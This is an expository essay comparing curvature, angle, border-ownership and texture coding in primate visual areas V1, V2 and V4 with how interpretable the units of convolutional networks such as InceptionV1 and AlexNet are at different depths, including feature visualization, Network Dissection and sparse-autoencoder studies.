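An end-stopped cell responds less when a line extends beyond a certain length. Hubel and Wiesel, who called such cells hypercomplex, noticed that they could respond to curves. Allan Dobbins, Steven Zucker and Max Cynader turned this observation into a model in *Endstopped neurons in the visual cortex as a substrate for calculating curvature* (1987). They subtracted the output of one simple cell from that of another with the same preferred orientation but a shorter receptive field. In a simplified form,

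r = max(0, S − w · L),

where S is the output of the short cell, L that of the long one, and w a weight that makes the two cancel for a long straight line. A curve soon bends away from the long cell's receptive field, so L falls while S hardly changes. If the long field is three times the length of the short one, w is 1/3, and some made-up values show the effect.

| Stimulus | S | L | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
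| Long straight line | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gentle curve | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Tight curve | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Short bar | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Dobbins and colleagues also recorded from V1 in cats. The end-stopped cells were selective for curvature and the others were not.

End-stopping has two weaknesses as a signal of curvature, as the table shows. The short bar produces the strongest response, so a strong response could come from either a curve or a line that stops. An arch and a cup of the same tightness also produce the same response, although some of the cat cells did respond differently to them. *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation* describes a model that solves the second problem. The model takes a simple cell's response and subtracts the responses of two complex cells, displaced in opposite directions along the simple cell's preferred orientation.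 If all three cells prefer the same orientation, the result depends on how tight the curve is. If the displaced cells prefer other orientations, it also depends on which way the curve bends. For example, subtracting a "falling" cell on the left and a "rising" cell on the right suppresses the response to a cup but not to an arch. The negative weights in the simplified arch detector for mixed3b have the same effect.

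Zucker, Dobbins and Iverson (1990), in *On the Computational Neurobiology of Curve Detection*, treated each end-stopped cell as a joint estimate of orientation and curvature. A single estimate is coarse, so their algorithm compares it with those of neighbouring cells. Two estimates strengthen each other if both lines could be tangents to one circle of the estimated curvature, and weaken each other otherwise. Two or three rounds were enough in practice, and they suggested that connections in both directions between V1 and V2 might carry them out. The geometry is close to that of the curve circuit in InceptionV1, where the positive weights also come from lines tangent to the curve, but the network needs only forward connections. *Curvature Sensitive Cells in the Modular Structures of The Visual Cortex* (Citti and Liontou, 2026) proposes another model of how the cortex organises curvature-sensitive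 cells.

End-stopped cells may also serve as detectors of line ends for V2. People often see a border where a set of lines stops abruptly, even if the brightness does not change there. Many V2 neurons respond to these illusory contours, and according to Pasupathy (2006), researchers think they do so by pooling several end-stopped V1 cells. The curvature model shows that end-stopped cells carry information about curves, but not that later areas use it.

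### Angles and mixed orientations in V2

In *Selectivity for Complex Shapes in Primate Visual Area V2* (2000), Jay Hegdé and David Van Essen measured how V2 cells in awake macaques responded to 128 patterns, including bars, ordinary gratings, angles, crossings, arcs, circles, and gratings with circular or hyperbolic stripes. About a third of the cells responded differently to different kinds of complex shape. Many cells responded significantly more to their best complex shape than to their best bar or ordinary grating.

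A stimulus set this broad contains only a few angles, so Ito and Komatsu (2004) tested angles systematically in *Representation of Angles Embedded within Contour Stimuli in Area V2*. Each stimulus was a pair of half-lines that ran from the centre of a neuron's receptive field to beyond its edge. Each half-line could point in 12 directions, which gives 66 pairs, six of which form straight lines. Of 114 neurons in the upper layers of V2, 91 responded selectively to these stimuli, and 41 preferred wide angles of 60 to 150 degrees. About a quarter of the neurons were highly selective for one angle.

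But these neurons are probably not angle detectors. When Ito and Komatsu showed the half-lines separately, a neuron's preferred direction usually matched one or both arms of its preferred angle, and the best half-line alone drove the neuron about as strongly as the best angle. Ito and Komatsu's *2009 Fiscal Year Final Research Report* describes later work on anaesthetised monkeys, in which V2 neurons with end-stopping on one side represented one half-line of the preferred angle. This fits the end-stopping model, because a half-line ends in the middle of the receptive field.

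The corner-selective neurons that Tang, Lee and colleagues found in V1 respond more to the whole corner than to either arm, so by this criterion they are better corner detectors than the V2 neurons. The comparison is not quite fair, because Ito and Komatsu's lines extended beyond the receptive field, but it still makes it hard to claim that corner detection begins in V2. In a commentary on the V2 results, Boynton (2004) called them apparently consistent with a very simple model, while noting that responses to combinations of lines imply some nonlinear interaction between inputs from V1.

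In *Neurons in monkey visual area V2 encode combinations of orientations* (2007), Akiyuki Anzai, Xinmiao Peng and Van Essen mapped orientation preferences region by region within a receptive field, without choosing a list of shapes beforehand. Some neurons preferred much the same orientation throughout, while others preferred different orientations in different places. *Receptive field structure of monkey V2 neurons for encoding orientation contrast* reports a similar experiment, in which researchers flashed small patches of grating for 40 milliseconds each at 19 locations in and around each receptive field. In 21 of 42 neurons, orientation tuning varied significantly with location.

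A neuron with this kind of map could respond to a corner, a curve or a border between two textures. The map describes the neuron's structure better than any of these labels, but it doesn't show which of these features the neuron's output is useful for. In their maps, the other half of the neurons in the sample look much like V1 cells with larger receptive fields.

### Border ownership

An edge in an image usually belongs to the object on one side of it, and the surface on the other side continues behind the object. In *Coding of Border Ownership in Monkey Visual Cortex* (2000), Hong Zhou, Howard Friedman and Rüdiger von der Heydt tested whether neurons respond differently depending on which side the object is on. They used two images that were identical within a neuron's receptive field, where both showed an edge with light on the left and dark on the right. In one image the edge was the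 right side of a light square, and in the other it was the left side of a dark square.

More than half of the neurons in V2 and V4 responded differently to the two images, compared with 18% of neurons in the upper layers of V1. Each of these border-ownership neurons responded more strongly when the object was on a particular side of the edge. Zhou and colleagues also reversed the contrast of every display to separate the effect of the object's side from the effect of the edge's polarity. Most of the border-ownership neurons were sensitive to both. The difference between responses to the two sides appeared within 25 milliseconds of the start of the response. In V2 and V4 it hardly depended on the square's size, for squares up to 21 degrees across.

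A typical V2 receptive field is only about 1.4 degrees wide, so the information about the square must come from the surround, which also influences V1 neurons. A mixed3b boundary unit is unaffected by anything outside its receptive field, and the best-known ones, such as unit 345, respond regardless of which side has the finer texture. Nobody has shown that mixed3b contains a counterpart to border ownership.

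When Zhou and colleagues used more complex figures, some of these neurons kept their preferred side and others stopped distinguishing between the sides, but few reversed their preference.

### Textures and matched noise

V1 neurons also show some selectivity for angles, mixed orientations and border ownership. In *A functional and perceptual signature of the second visual area in primates* (2013), Jeremy Freeman, Corey Ziemba and colleagues used synthetic textures instead of shapes to look for a property that separates V2 from V1 more clearly.

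To make one of these textures, a program analyses a photograph of a material such as bark or gravel, using filters of many orientations and sizes that resemble the simple and complex cells of V1. It measures the average output of each filter and the correlations between outputs at neighbouring positions, orientations and sizes. The program then starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image has the same statistics as the photograph. Different starting noise gives a different sample of the same texture, with its features in different places.

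The matched noise has the same amount of each orientation and stripe width as the texture, but its phases are random, which destroys the alignments that produce edges, lines and blobs. A V1 cell that measures the energy at one orientation and stripe width should respond about equally to both images, while a cell that depends on how the outputs of several filters occur together should respond differently to them.

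Freeman and colleagues used 15 families of texture with 15 samples each, and the same number of noise images. They summarised each neuron's preference as

M = (T − N) / (T + N),

where T is its average response to the texture samples and N its average response to the noise. A neuron that fires 12 times a second for textures and 8 times for noise has an M of 4/20, or 0.2. Most V2 neurons responded more to the textures than to the noise, and V1 neurons generally did not. Brain scans of people showed the same difference between the areas. The textures that people could most easily tell from noise were also the ones that produced the largest differences in V2.

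This result separates V2 from V1 better than the experiments with angles do, but it describes the population more than any one cell. Each texture family combines hundreds of statistics, and M does not show which of them a neuron depends on, so two neurons could both have an M of 0.2 because of completely different features. Similarly, knowing that a unit in mixed3b prefers photographs to noise would not tell us which feature it detects. Averaging over samples also removes any information about where in the receptive field a feature has to be.

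Some evidence suggests that animals use this information. El-Shamayleh and Movshon (2011) cite experiments in which macaques with damage to V2 and V4 became significantly worse at distinguishing textures. According to Pasupathy's chapter, damage to V2 also impairs discrimination of shapes defined by more complex cues, but not of shapes defined by brightness.

### A model trained one layer at a time

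Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023), in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, compared networks using recordings of 103 V2 neurons from the texture experiments. They first surveyed models on BrainScore, a platform that scores networks on how well they predict neural recordings. Networks that classify ImageNet photographs more accurately also tend to behave more like people in recognition tests (correlation 0.57). They tend to predict IT responses somewhat better too, although this trend reverses above 70% accuracy. But accuracy has no correlation, or a slightly negative one, with how well a network predicts V1 and V2 responses.

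Parthasarathy and colleagues suspect that training on the final label constrains the early layers too little. A deep network can reach the right label from many different sets of early features, so improving its accuracy needn't make those features more like the ones in the cortex. Another possible reason is that V1 and V2 also send signals to the dorsal stream, so their responses have to support more than object recognition.

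Their alternative has two convolutional stages, each of which learns its own task without labels. The program distorts an image patch in two different ways and computes a set of features for each version. Let cᵢⱼ be the correlation, over many patches, between feature i of one version and feature j of the other. Training minimises

Σ (1 − cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ cᵢⱼ²,

where the second sum covers all pairs of different features. The first term is small when each feature survives the distortion, and the second when different features carry different information. The first stage learns from patches 48 pixels wide with mild distortions, and the second from patches 96 pixels wide with stronger ones. No error signal passes from the second stage back to the first.

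This model predicted the V2 responses better than any other model on BrainScore at the time. Matching the difficulty of the task to each stage was essential. An earlier method also trained layer by layer but gave every layer the strong distortions meant for a whole network, and it did worse than ordinary training. When the 15 texture families were ranked by their average M, the new model also gave a similar order to the real neurons. The rank correlation was 0.80, compared with 0.51 and 0.59 for the two other models Parthasarathy and colleagues tested this way.

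The recordings also show how much V2 neurons differ from one another. A hand-built model of V1 explained nearly 30% of the variance in V2 as a whole, but at least 57% in the best-predicted quarter of the neurons and at most 14% in the worst-predicted quarter. The new model had its clearest advantage in that last group, though every model did badly there. Because all 450 images were textures or noise, the test doesn't measure how well a model accounts for responses to corners or for border ownership.

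When Parthasarathy and colleagues froze the two stages and trained the rest of AlexNet on top of them, the network recognised distorted images 4 to 10% better than other versions of AlexNet. Its errors were also more consistent with those of people, scoring 0.211 for consistency compared with 0.165 for the standard version and 0.43 between two people. A front end that resembles V2 may therefore help with recognition in ways that accuracy on ordinary photographs does not measure.

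### Boundary curvature in V4

Neurons in V4 can be described more compactly, at least for simple shapes. In *Shape Representation in Area V4*, Pasupathy and Connor (2001) recorded from 109 V4 neurons in awake macaques. They showed the animals 362 images, made from 51 closed shapes, such as discs, drops and stars, at up to eight rotations each. Unlike the isolated curves and angles used in earlier V4 experiments, closed shapes have an inside and a centre, so a curve can be convex or concave and can be on the left or right of the shape.

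Every point on a shape's outline has a curvature c, from −1 for a sharp concavity to 1 for a sharp convexity, and an angular position a around the shape's centre. The tuning function is

R = k · max [exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²)],

where the maximum runs over the points on the outline. The values μ_c and μ_a are the neuron's preferred curvature and position, σ_c and σ_a set how tolerant it is of deviations, and k scales the result. Only the best-matching point on the outline counts.

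One neuron had μ_c = 1, σ_c = 0.39, μ_a = 180° and σ_a = 23°, so it preferred a sharp point on the left of a shape. For a shape with such a point, the function gives its highest value, k. The prediction falls to 0.61k if the point is 23° away from the preferred position, and to 0.37k if the point is also blunter, with a curvature of 0.61. Rotating the shape by 90° reduces the prediction almost to zero, unless another part of the outline matches. For this neuron, the predictions correlated with the responses at 0.76. The median correlation across the 109 neurons was 0.48, which corresponds to about 23% of the variance before any correction for noise.

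By Pasupathy and Connor's account, V4 neurons distinguish convex curves from concave ones, which mixed3b curve detectors largely do not. An arc that bulges to the left can be the left side of a disc, where it is convex, or the edge of a bite taken out of the disc's right side, where it is concave. A V4 neuron that prefers one of these should respond little to the other. The mixed3b units respond to the arc's orientation, and filling in the shape on one side makes little difference. V4 tuning therefore combines curvature with something like border ownership, which is information about which side of an edge belongs to the shape.

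Later imaging experiments found that V4 neurons with similar preferences lie close together. *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4* (Tang, Song and colleagues, 2020) reports patches less than a millimetre across where neurons preferred curved contours to straight-edged ones, although neighbouring neurons still differed considerably in their other preferences. *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* reports separate patches for curves and corners, with neurons tuned to the whole feature instead of to the orientations within it. Ito and Komatsu had not found this kind of tuning in V2.

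End-stopping explains only part of the preference for curves. One study of single V4 neurons found a strong correlation between the two, but *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey* reports that their maps overlap by only about a third. *The Emergence of Tuning to Global Shape Properties of Radial Frequency Patterns* notes that researchers have called V4 "curvature emergent" because earlier areas do not appear to process curvature. The curve-preferring neurons in V1 contradict a strict version of this claim. Such neurons may be scattered in earlier areas, where a map of whole patches of cortex would miss them, and cluster only in V4.

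### The same shapes shown to AlexNet

Pasupathy and Connor's tuning function can't be applied directly to an image. Its input is the curvature along a shape's outline, which is easy to measure for a white shape on a black screen but not for a photograph. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, looked for units that behave as the function describes in AlexNet, which accepts any image. They showed the network the same 362 shapes and fitted the function to its units as if they were neurons.

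Many units fitted well. In most layers, the median correlation was slightly higher than the raw V4 figure but lower than the noise-corrected one. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none matched the best units of the trained network.

A V4 neuron also keeps its preferences when a shape moves within its receptive field. In one neuron, responses to 56 shapes at the centre had a correlation of 0.97 with responses to the same shapes a sixth of a field away. Pospisil and colleagues measured this consistency in AlexNet with a score that is 1 if a unit's responses to the shapes keep the same order and relative spacing at every position, and 0 if its responses at different positions are unrelated. Unlike the fit to the tuning function, the score rose steeply with depth. Only the last four of the eight layers reached or exceeded typical V4 values.

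| Unit | Fit to the tuning function | Position score | Photographs that excite it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2-113 | 0.76 | 0.70 | Lines at one orientation |
| Conv3-156 | 0.67 | 0.79 | Lower borders of light objects, especially dog paws |
| Conv5-144 | 0.65 | 0.89 | Upward points, such as wolf ears and steeples |
| FC7-3591 | 0.78 | 0.91 | Starfish and upright ears |

Conv2-113, a unit in the second layer, shows how testing with shapes alone can mislead. Its responses to the shapes suggest that it detects a sharp point at the upper left, but in photographs it responds to lines at one angle, whether or not they are part of an object's outline. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded at 87% of its maximum, but the shapes ranked in a completely different order by response. Units in the third to fifth layers responded more specifically to parts of outlines,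 and Pospisil and colleagues consider these the best working models of V4. Units in the last layers responded four to eight times as strongly to the best photograph as to the best shape, so curvature was probably only one of several things that affected their responses.

Pospisil and colleagues also fitted single AlexNet units directly to the V4 neurons. The tuning function predicted the responses of 56 neurons better, and an AlexNet unit did better for 53, but the difference was statistically significant for only 21. The tuning function, with five adjustable parameters, therefore did about as well as the best of 22,096 units. For most neurons, the function and the unit also seemed to capture much the same part of the response.

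### Whether the match was to be expected

In comments that the journal published along with the replies, the reviewers wrote that the study's result seemed inevitable. They argued that evolution and training had adapted both systems to natural images, where object borders matter, and that engineers had designed convolutional networks to tolerate shifts in position. They asked what the match revealed about the mechanism in the cortex.

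Pospisil and colleagues replied that AlexNet and the macaque visual system had much less in common than this suggested. The macaques grew up in an animal colony and had probably never seen most of the objects in ImageNet. AlexNet has no feedback connections and never has to grasp objects. Neuroscientists had also not agreed on what V4 neurons respond to, so nobody could have been sure that units in a network would respond to the same things. They added that critics could have called a negative result unsurprising too, because the systems are so different.

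Their best reply is that the untrained network had the same convolutions and pooling but very little tolerance to shifts in its deep layers. A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so moving a shape moves the pattern of activity with it. But a single unit needs suitable weights to respond to the shape in the same way before and after the move, and only training provided those weights.

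The objection is stronger for curvature itself. Pospisil and colleagues suggest that the statistics of object boundaries are similar across many kinds of images and useful for many tasks, which is close to what the reviewers had said. The match is then evidence that boundary curvature is useful to represent, but it gives little information about how V4 computes it. Researchers could compare AlexNet's circuit with V4's if they could trace the inputs of a V4 neuron.

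### Why V2 has no catalogue

Freeman and colleagues wrote in 2013 that there was no generally accepted account of what V2 does, partly because no simple response property reliably distinguished its neurons from those in V1. Mixed3a and mixed3b seem much better understood, since researchers have sorted many of their units into families. But nobody can sum up mixed3b in a sentence either, because it contains curve detectors, double-curve units, boundary detectors and units for fur, among others. A comparable account of V2 would be a list of cell types, and experiments so far have produced only fragments of one.

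Ito and Komatsu found that 80% of their neurons were selective among angles and lines, Zhou and colleagues found border ownership in more than half of theirs, and most of Freeman and colleagues' neurons preferred textures to noise. If the samples are comparable, many neurons must have at least two of these properties. We don't know which properties occur together, because each group tested its own neurons with its own images. *A comparative study of shape representation in macaque visual areas V2 and V4* used matched shapes in the two areas, but every characteristic it tested affected responses in both.

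This part of the problem comes from the limits of recording, and AlexNet shows how misleading a single test can be. Conv2-113 appeared to be a detector of sharp points based on 362 noiseless responses to shapes, until tests with photographs and shifts in position corrected that label. A V2 neuron tested only with angles, or only with textures, could have an equally misleading label.

Better recordings might still not produce a neat catalogue of V2 neurons. Border ownership depends on parts of the image far outside the classical receptive field, so no picture of a preferred local feature can capture it. Many V2 neurons differ from V1 neurons only in degree. V2 neurons may also mix unrelated features, as the double-curve unit in mixed3b mixes two curves. If so, a list of single cells would be the wrong format no matter how long the recordings lasted. Researchers could estimate how much of the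 difficulty comes from the experiments by studying mixed3b under limits like those in V2. They would test one random hundred of its units with only angles and another hundred with only textures, without seeing the weights, and measure how much of the catalogue of mixed3b units they could recover.

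## How understanding changes with depth in convolutional networks

Mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1, contains the curve and boundary detectors, which are among the best understood units in any network. It also contains many units that nobody can describe well. When the OpenAI group sorted the units of the first five layers into families, they found many in mixed3b that can't be described simply in terms of lines or textures but aren't specific to any object either. Some seem to be a step toward detecting animal body parts, but they still respond to many other things.

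The first layer, conv2d0, is more orderly. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter article about this catalogue, 85% of its filters fall into two families, one for lines and one for colour contrast, while mixed3b has over a dozen families. But some units in the early layers are also hard to categorise. About 15% of conv2d0 lies outside the two families, and Gorton needed a sparse autoencoder to make sense of one unit in conv2d1. The group also admitted that some families were categories of convenience and that many units had received only a few minutes of attention, so an uncategorised unit may be hard to understand or may just not have been studied enough.

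Olah (2020) estimated in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 or so units "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the five catalogued layers, which have 1,056 units, the group understood about 845 units there and about 2,155 of the nearly 9,000 in later layers, or about a quarter. This difference probably exaggerates how much harder the later units are to understand, because the group had chosen to start near the input.

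### What the later layers respond to

The layers after mixed3b are mixed4a to mixed4e, then mixed5a and mixed5b. The appendix to *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, shows synthesized images for the units of these layers. The article calls the network by its other name, GoogLeNet. The images do not simply get more confusing with depth.

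Visualizations of units in mixed3a and mixed3b mostly show textures. Parts of objects, such as dog eyes, appear in mixed4a. Mixed4b has a billiard ball detector and a unit for trees standing between ground and sky. Mixed4c has many wheel detectors and units that respond only to dogs on leashes, and the article calls it probably the most rewarding layer to explore. Units that respond to several unrelated things become noticeable in mixed4d. In mixed4e, one unit responds to turtle shells and fretted instruments, and another to satellite dishes and sombreros, which are unrelated but look alike.

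The synthesized images become harder to read in mixed5a, although many units there still have specific subjects, such as candles or brass instruments. In mixed5b the images are "mostly nonsensical collages", and the units no longer seem to stand for meaningful ideas. By this informal account, which uses hand-picked examples, units are easiest to name in the middle of the network, several layers after the uncategorised units of mixed3b.

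### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured description more systematically. They assembled a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, people had marked the exact pixels. A program then finds the activation level that a unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, marks the regions above that level, and compares them with the pixels labelled with each concept. The score is the intersection over union,

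IoU = (pixels in both) / (pixels in either),

with both counts taken over the whole collection. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit gets the label with the highest score.

That threshold is low. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 2,000 pixels, and the two overlap on 200 pixels. The score is 200/2,800, or 0.07, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though 80% of the pixels it marks are not part of a dog. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

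They also asked people to judge descriptions of the units in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Each rater saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. The table shows how many units had a human-written description that raters accepted, and how often raters also accepted the program's label for those units.

| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Share of the layer | Program's labels accepted |
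|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 71% |

Conv5 scores highest in this table and conv1 among the lowest, but the scores don't measure understanding in general, since anyone can read a conv1 filter straight from its weights. Conv1's low score has more to do with language, because English has words for lamps and dogs but no everyday word for a striped pattern of a certain width and angle. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their colour and texture labels suited only a minority of the describable units in the lowest layer, and suggest that people agree more easily about objects and parts than about shapes and textures.

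A unit can be mislabelled when none of the available labels describes what it detects. In results published by MIT CSAIL, where Bau and colleagues worked, only 13 of the 96 units in the first layer of one network match any concept. Five of them are labelled "veined" and one is labelled "sky". A first-layer unit sees too small a patch to recognise sky, so it presumably responds to something common in skies, such as a smooth area of blue. For the third layer of a network trained on different images, MIT CSAIL lists matches for 110 of 384 units, including dogs, wheels and necks.

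The OpenAI group had the same objection to such labels in mixed3b. Units that looked to them like curve, boundary or eye detectors were weakly matched with objects that such an early layer could hardly detect. The program's best match for unit 372 was "cat", but the unit seems to detect whiskers pointing to the left. Most whiskers in photographs belong to cats, so overlap with labelled cats does little to show which description is right.

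Network Dissection gives stronger evidence that single units are worth describing. If units were not special, random mixtures of them would be just as easy to name. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activity of conv5, which replaces its 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could reverse it, but the number of distinct concepts matched fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The units of this deep layer are therefore much easier to name than random mixtures, although some specially chosen mixtures may be easier still.

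How well researchers can describe units rises and falls with depth rather than declining steadily. Descriptions are poor for many units that detect neither edges nor objects, better for units that respond to familiar objects and parts, and poor again in the last layer of InceptionV1.

### Predicting which image excites a unit

Even a good label might not help much in predicting a unit's responses. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) directly tested such predictions in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Online workers saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that excited it least, then had to choose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The experiment covered 767 units from nine networks, and 30 people judged each unit.

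When the example images were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time. Chance is 50%, so if people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it 60% of the time (0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8). The task doesn't require people to describe in words what a unit responds to, so they can do well with a unit that responds to cats and cars if the examples include both.

In most of the networks, a layer's position did not correlate substantially with its score. The exceptions were a ResNet and a vision transformer, both trained on 400 million images with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, where people did better on later layers. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret at the expense of early ones.

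This is the most direct evidence against a steady decline in prediction, but it does not cover the whole range of depth. The researchers left out the first convolutional layers because their filters are easy to inspect directly, and in InceptionV1 they sampled only from mixed3a onwards. The comparison therefore lacked the layers that researchers understand best. They also sampled only about 84 units from each network, or few per layer, so the experiment could have missed a modest trend.

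The pairs of new photographs were also the easiest possible, because they came from the very top and bottom of the unit's activation range. For two ResNets, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs, chosen at the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and units that people had found easy in the first version did not reliably stay easy. People can often recognise what drives a unit to its maximum, but they are much worse at predicting its less extreme responses. The harder tests did not compare layers, so they don't show whether this weakness grows with depth.

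Synthesized images helped less than photographs in all the networks, and people using them in the harder test scored close to chance. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2023) also showed that feature visualizations can mislead. They built networks whose visualizations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to the units' responses to photographs. This is possible because a synthesized image can be very unlike any photograph, and a network may process the two differently. Units in mixed5b may therefore respond to something sensible in photographs even though their synthesized images look strange. Clear images can mislead too, so they need support from other evidence, such as the drawn curves and hand-labelled photographs that the OpenAI group used for curve detectors.

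Testing every unit in InceptionV1 with people would cost around $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the people with a program that makes the same choice by comparing how similar the images are. Its scores correlate well with the human ones, and they reproduce the human ranking of networks, as shown on Brendel Group's companion website, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The researchers scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that a layer's position and width both affect its score. Interpretability need not fall with depth, and it can rise, as in the CLIP networks. The program shares the main limitation of the human task, because both test recognition of extreme images, which is much easier than predicting responses in general.

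In the first layer, a filter's weights describe its response to any image briefly and exactly. By mixed3b, even the description "a curve in this orientation" misses large differences in how a unit responds to nearly identical curves. Responses therefore become harder to predict over the first few layers. The human experiments found no evidence of a further general decline in deeper layers, at least for images that produce extreme responses.

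### The "harder, then easier" conjecture

Olah has suggested that models first become harder to understand as they get stronger, and then easier. He is comparing different networks rather than layers within one network. His first example, a handwritten-digit classifier with no layers between input and output, is easy to understand because each digit has one grid of weights. Adding one layer between input and output makes the network very hard to understand. Large convolutional networks for small images are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still.

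One possible reason is that a weak network can't represent the right concepts and uses a messy mixture of rules instead. Another is that small datasets make a network more likely to memorise examples, which produces features that make little sense to people. Olah also acknowledged that the pattern might be specific to vision models, or to the ones he had studied.

He warned readers not to take the idea too seriously. He had drawn the graph for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition, and he called the observations behind it neither rigorous nor systematic. Zimmermann and colleagues' results also suggest that any improvement stopped with InceptionV1. None of the newer networks they tested was easier to interpret, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers scored somewhat worse despite classifying images more accurately.

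A similar dip may occur within a single network. In Bau and colleagues' table, the share of describable units is lowest in conv2 and then rises. In InceptionV1, the units that are hard to describe are in mixed3b, and the most rewarding layer to study is mixed4c. But this pattern comes from only two networks, and it concerns how easily people can name units, which they can do without understanding how the units work.

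### Sparse autoencoders in late layers

Some late units may be hard to name because each one contributes to several features. Researchers can test this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding features as directions across units. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reports that Gorton followed up the early-vision study with one of mixed5b, and found interpretable features in polysemantic units and a circuit between mixed5a and mixed5b. The layer's synthesized images had looked like collages, but this result suggests that mixed5b does represent nameable things, though often not one per unit.

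Bozoukov's study covers layers mixed4a to mixed4e. Each autoencoder has 16 times as many features as its layer has units, and keeps only the 32 strongest features at each position. Bozoukov trained each autoencoder on about a billion samples, taking the ten most active positions from each ImageNet photograph.

Many of the features in mixed4b respond to animals in a particular place or pose, such as those facing left. Mixed4c has both pose features and more general animal features, while features in mixed4d and mixed4e are often specific to a species or a breed of dog. Several kinds of feature are concentrated in one of a layer's parallel branches. In mixed4d, for example, the branch with 1×1 filters contributes heavily to colour features. The study gives examples of these tendencies rather than a full catalogue.

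More recent networks give similar results. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a ConvNeXt to tell types of aircraft apart and applied a sparse autoencoder to its final stage. Some features were interpretable and relevant to particular types of aircraft, but others still responded to several things, and the features located parts of the image only coarsely. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested autoencoder features on a broad range of image tasks and concluded that the features are semantically meaningful.

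These studies improve our descriptions of late-layer features more than our predictions of their responses. Researchers usually name a feature based on photographs that excite it strongly, but harder tests by Zimmermann and colleagues show that such photographs can reveal little about its ordinary responses. The name also doesn't explain how the network computes the feature.

### Whether deep features recur in other networks

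Even with sparse autoencoders, it is still unclear whether different networks learn the same deep features. Several networks share early features, such as curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. Bau and colleagues found object detectors in the deep layers of many networks, and networks trained on scenes had more of them than networks trained on single objects. Their examples include a lamp detector in a network trained on places and a bicycle-wheel detector in one trained on objects. InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet, which includes many breeds of dog, and this helps explain why it has so many features for fur, snouts and dog heads. Those features would not help a network trained only on aircraft.

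Two networks that both have dog detectors may build them differently, so researchers would have to compare the weights too, as with curve detectors. In 2020 Olah listed as an open question whether features and circuits recur across models. He added that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed to contain few meaningful features, so recurrence may depend heavily on what a network learns to do.

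### Mechanism beyond the curve detectors

Researchers can partly explain how some deep units work. Unit 447 of layer mixed4c, a car detector, takes input from units in mixed4b that detect wheels and windows. The weights from the wheel detector, unit 373, are positive at the bottom of the car detector's field, where a car's wheels would be. The window detector contributes mainly at the top. Researchers use the same method to explain the curve detectors, which combine short lines rather than parts of a car.

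But this explanation covers only the step from wheels to cars. It doesn't explain the wheel detector itself, which would require explaining its inputs in mixed4a, then their inputs, and so on back to the pixels. Cammarata and colleagues did this for the curve detectors, but their hand-written replacement stopped at mixed3b. The car example shows that a deep unit's weights can make sense, but nobody has tested the explanation by rebuilding the car detector from the pixels up.

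Polysemantic units make even one step harder to explain. If an input unit responds to both cat faces and car fronts, a positive weight from it could help the next unit detect either. In principle, autoencoder features solve this problem. If d is a feature's direction in one layer, e is a feature's direction in the next, and W contains the weights between the units, the weight between the two features is

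Σ dᵢ Wᵢⱼ eⱼ,

where the sum runs over every unit i in the first layer and every unit j in the second. With 0.6 and 0.8 as a feature's strengths in two input units, and weights of 1 and 0.5 from those units to a single output unit, the combined weight is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The calculation ignores any ReLU between the two sets of units, so it gives only part of the mechanism when the network has extra steps there.

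Bozoukov also describes a more indirect method, which involves deleting the activity associated with a feature, finding the activity in the next layer that changes most, and looking for the feature that best matches that change. One circuit in the study begins with features in mixed4b for animals facing left and right. These feed a feature in mixed4c, which feeds features in mixed4d for fluffy white fur and dog legs.

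This circuit is much less detailed than the one for curves. Bozoukov describes the mixed4c feature as a detector of animal faces in one passage and of animals near the bottom of the image in another. The links show which features influence which, but not what combination of inputs makes the network detect a dog's leg. Late-layer autoencoders have therefore recovered nameable features and some connections between them, but no mechanism as complete as that of the curve detectors.

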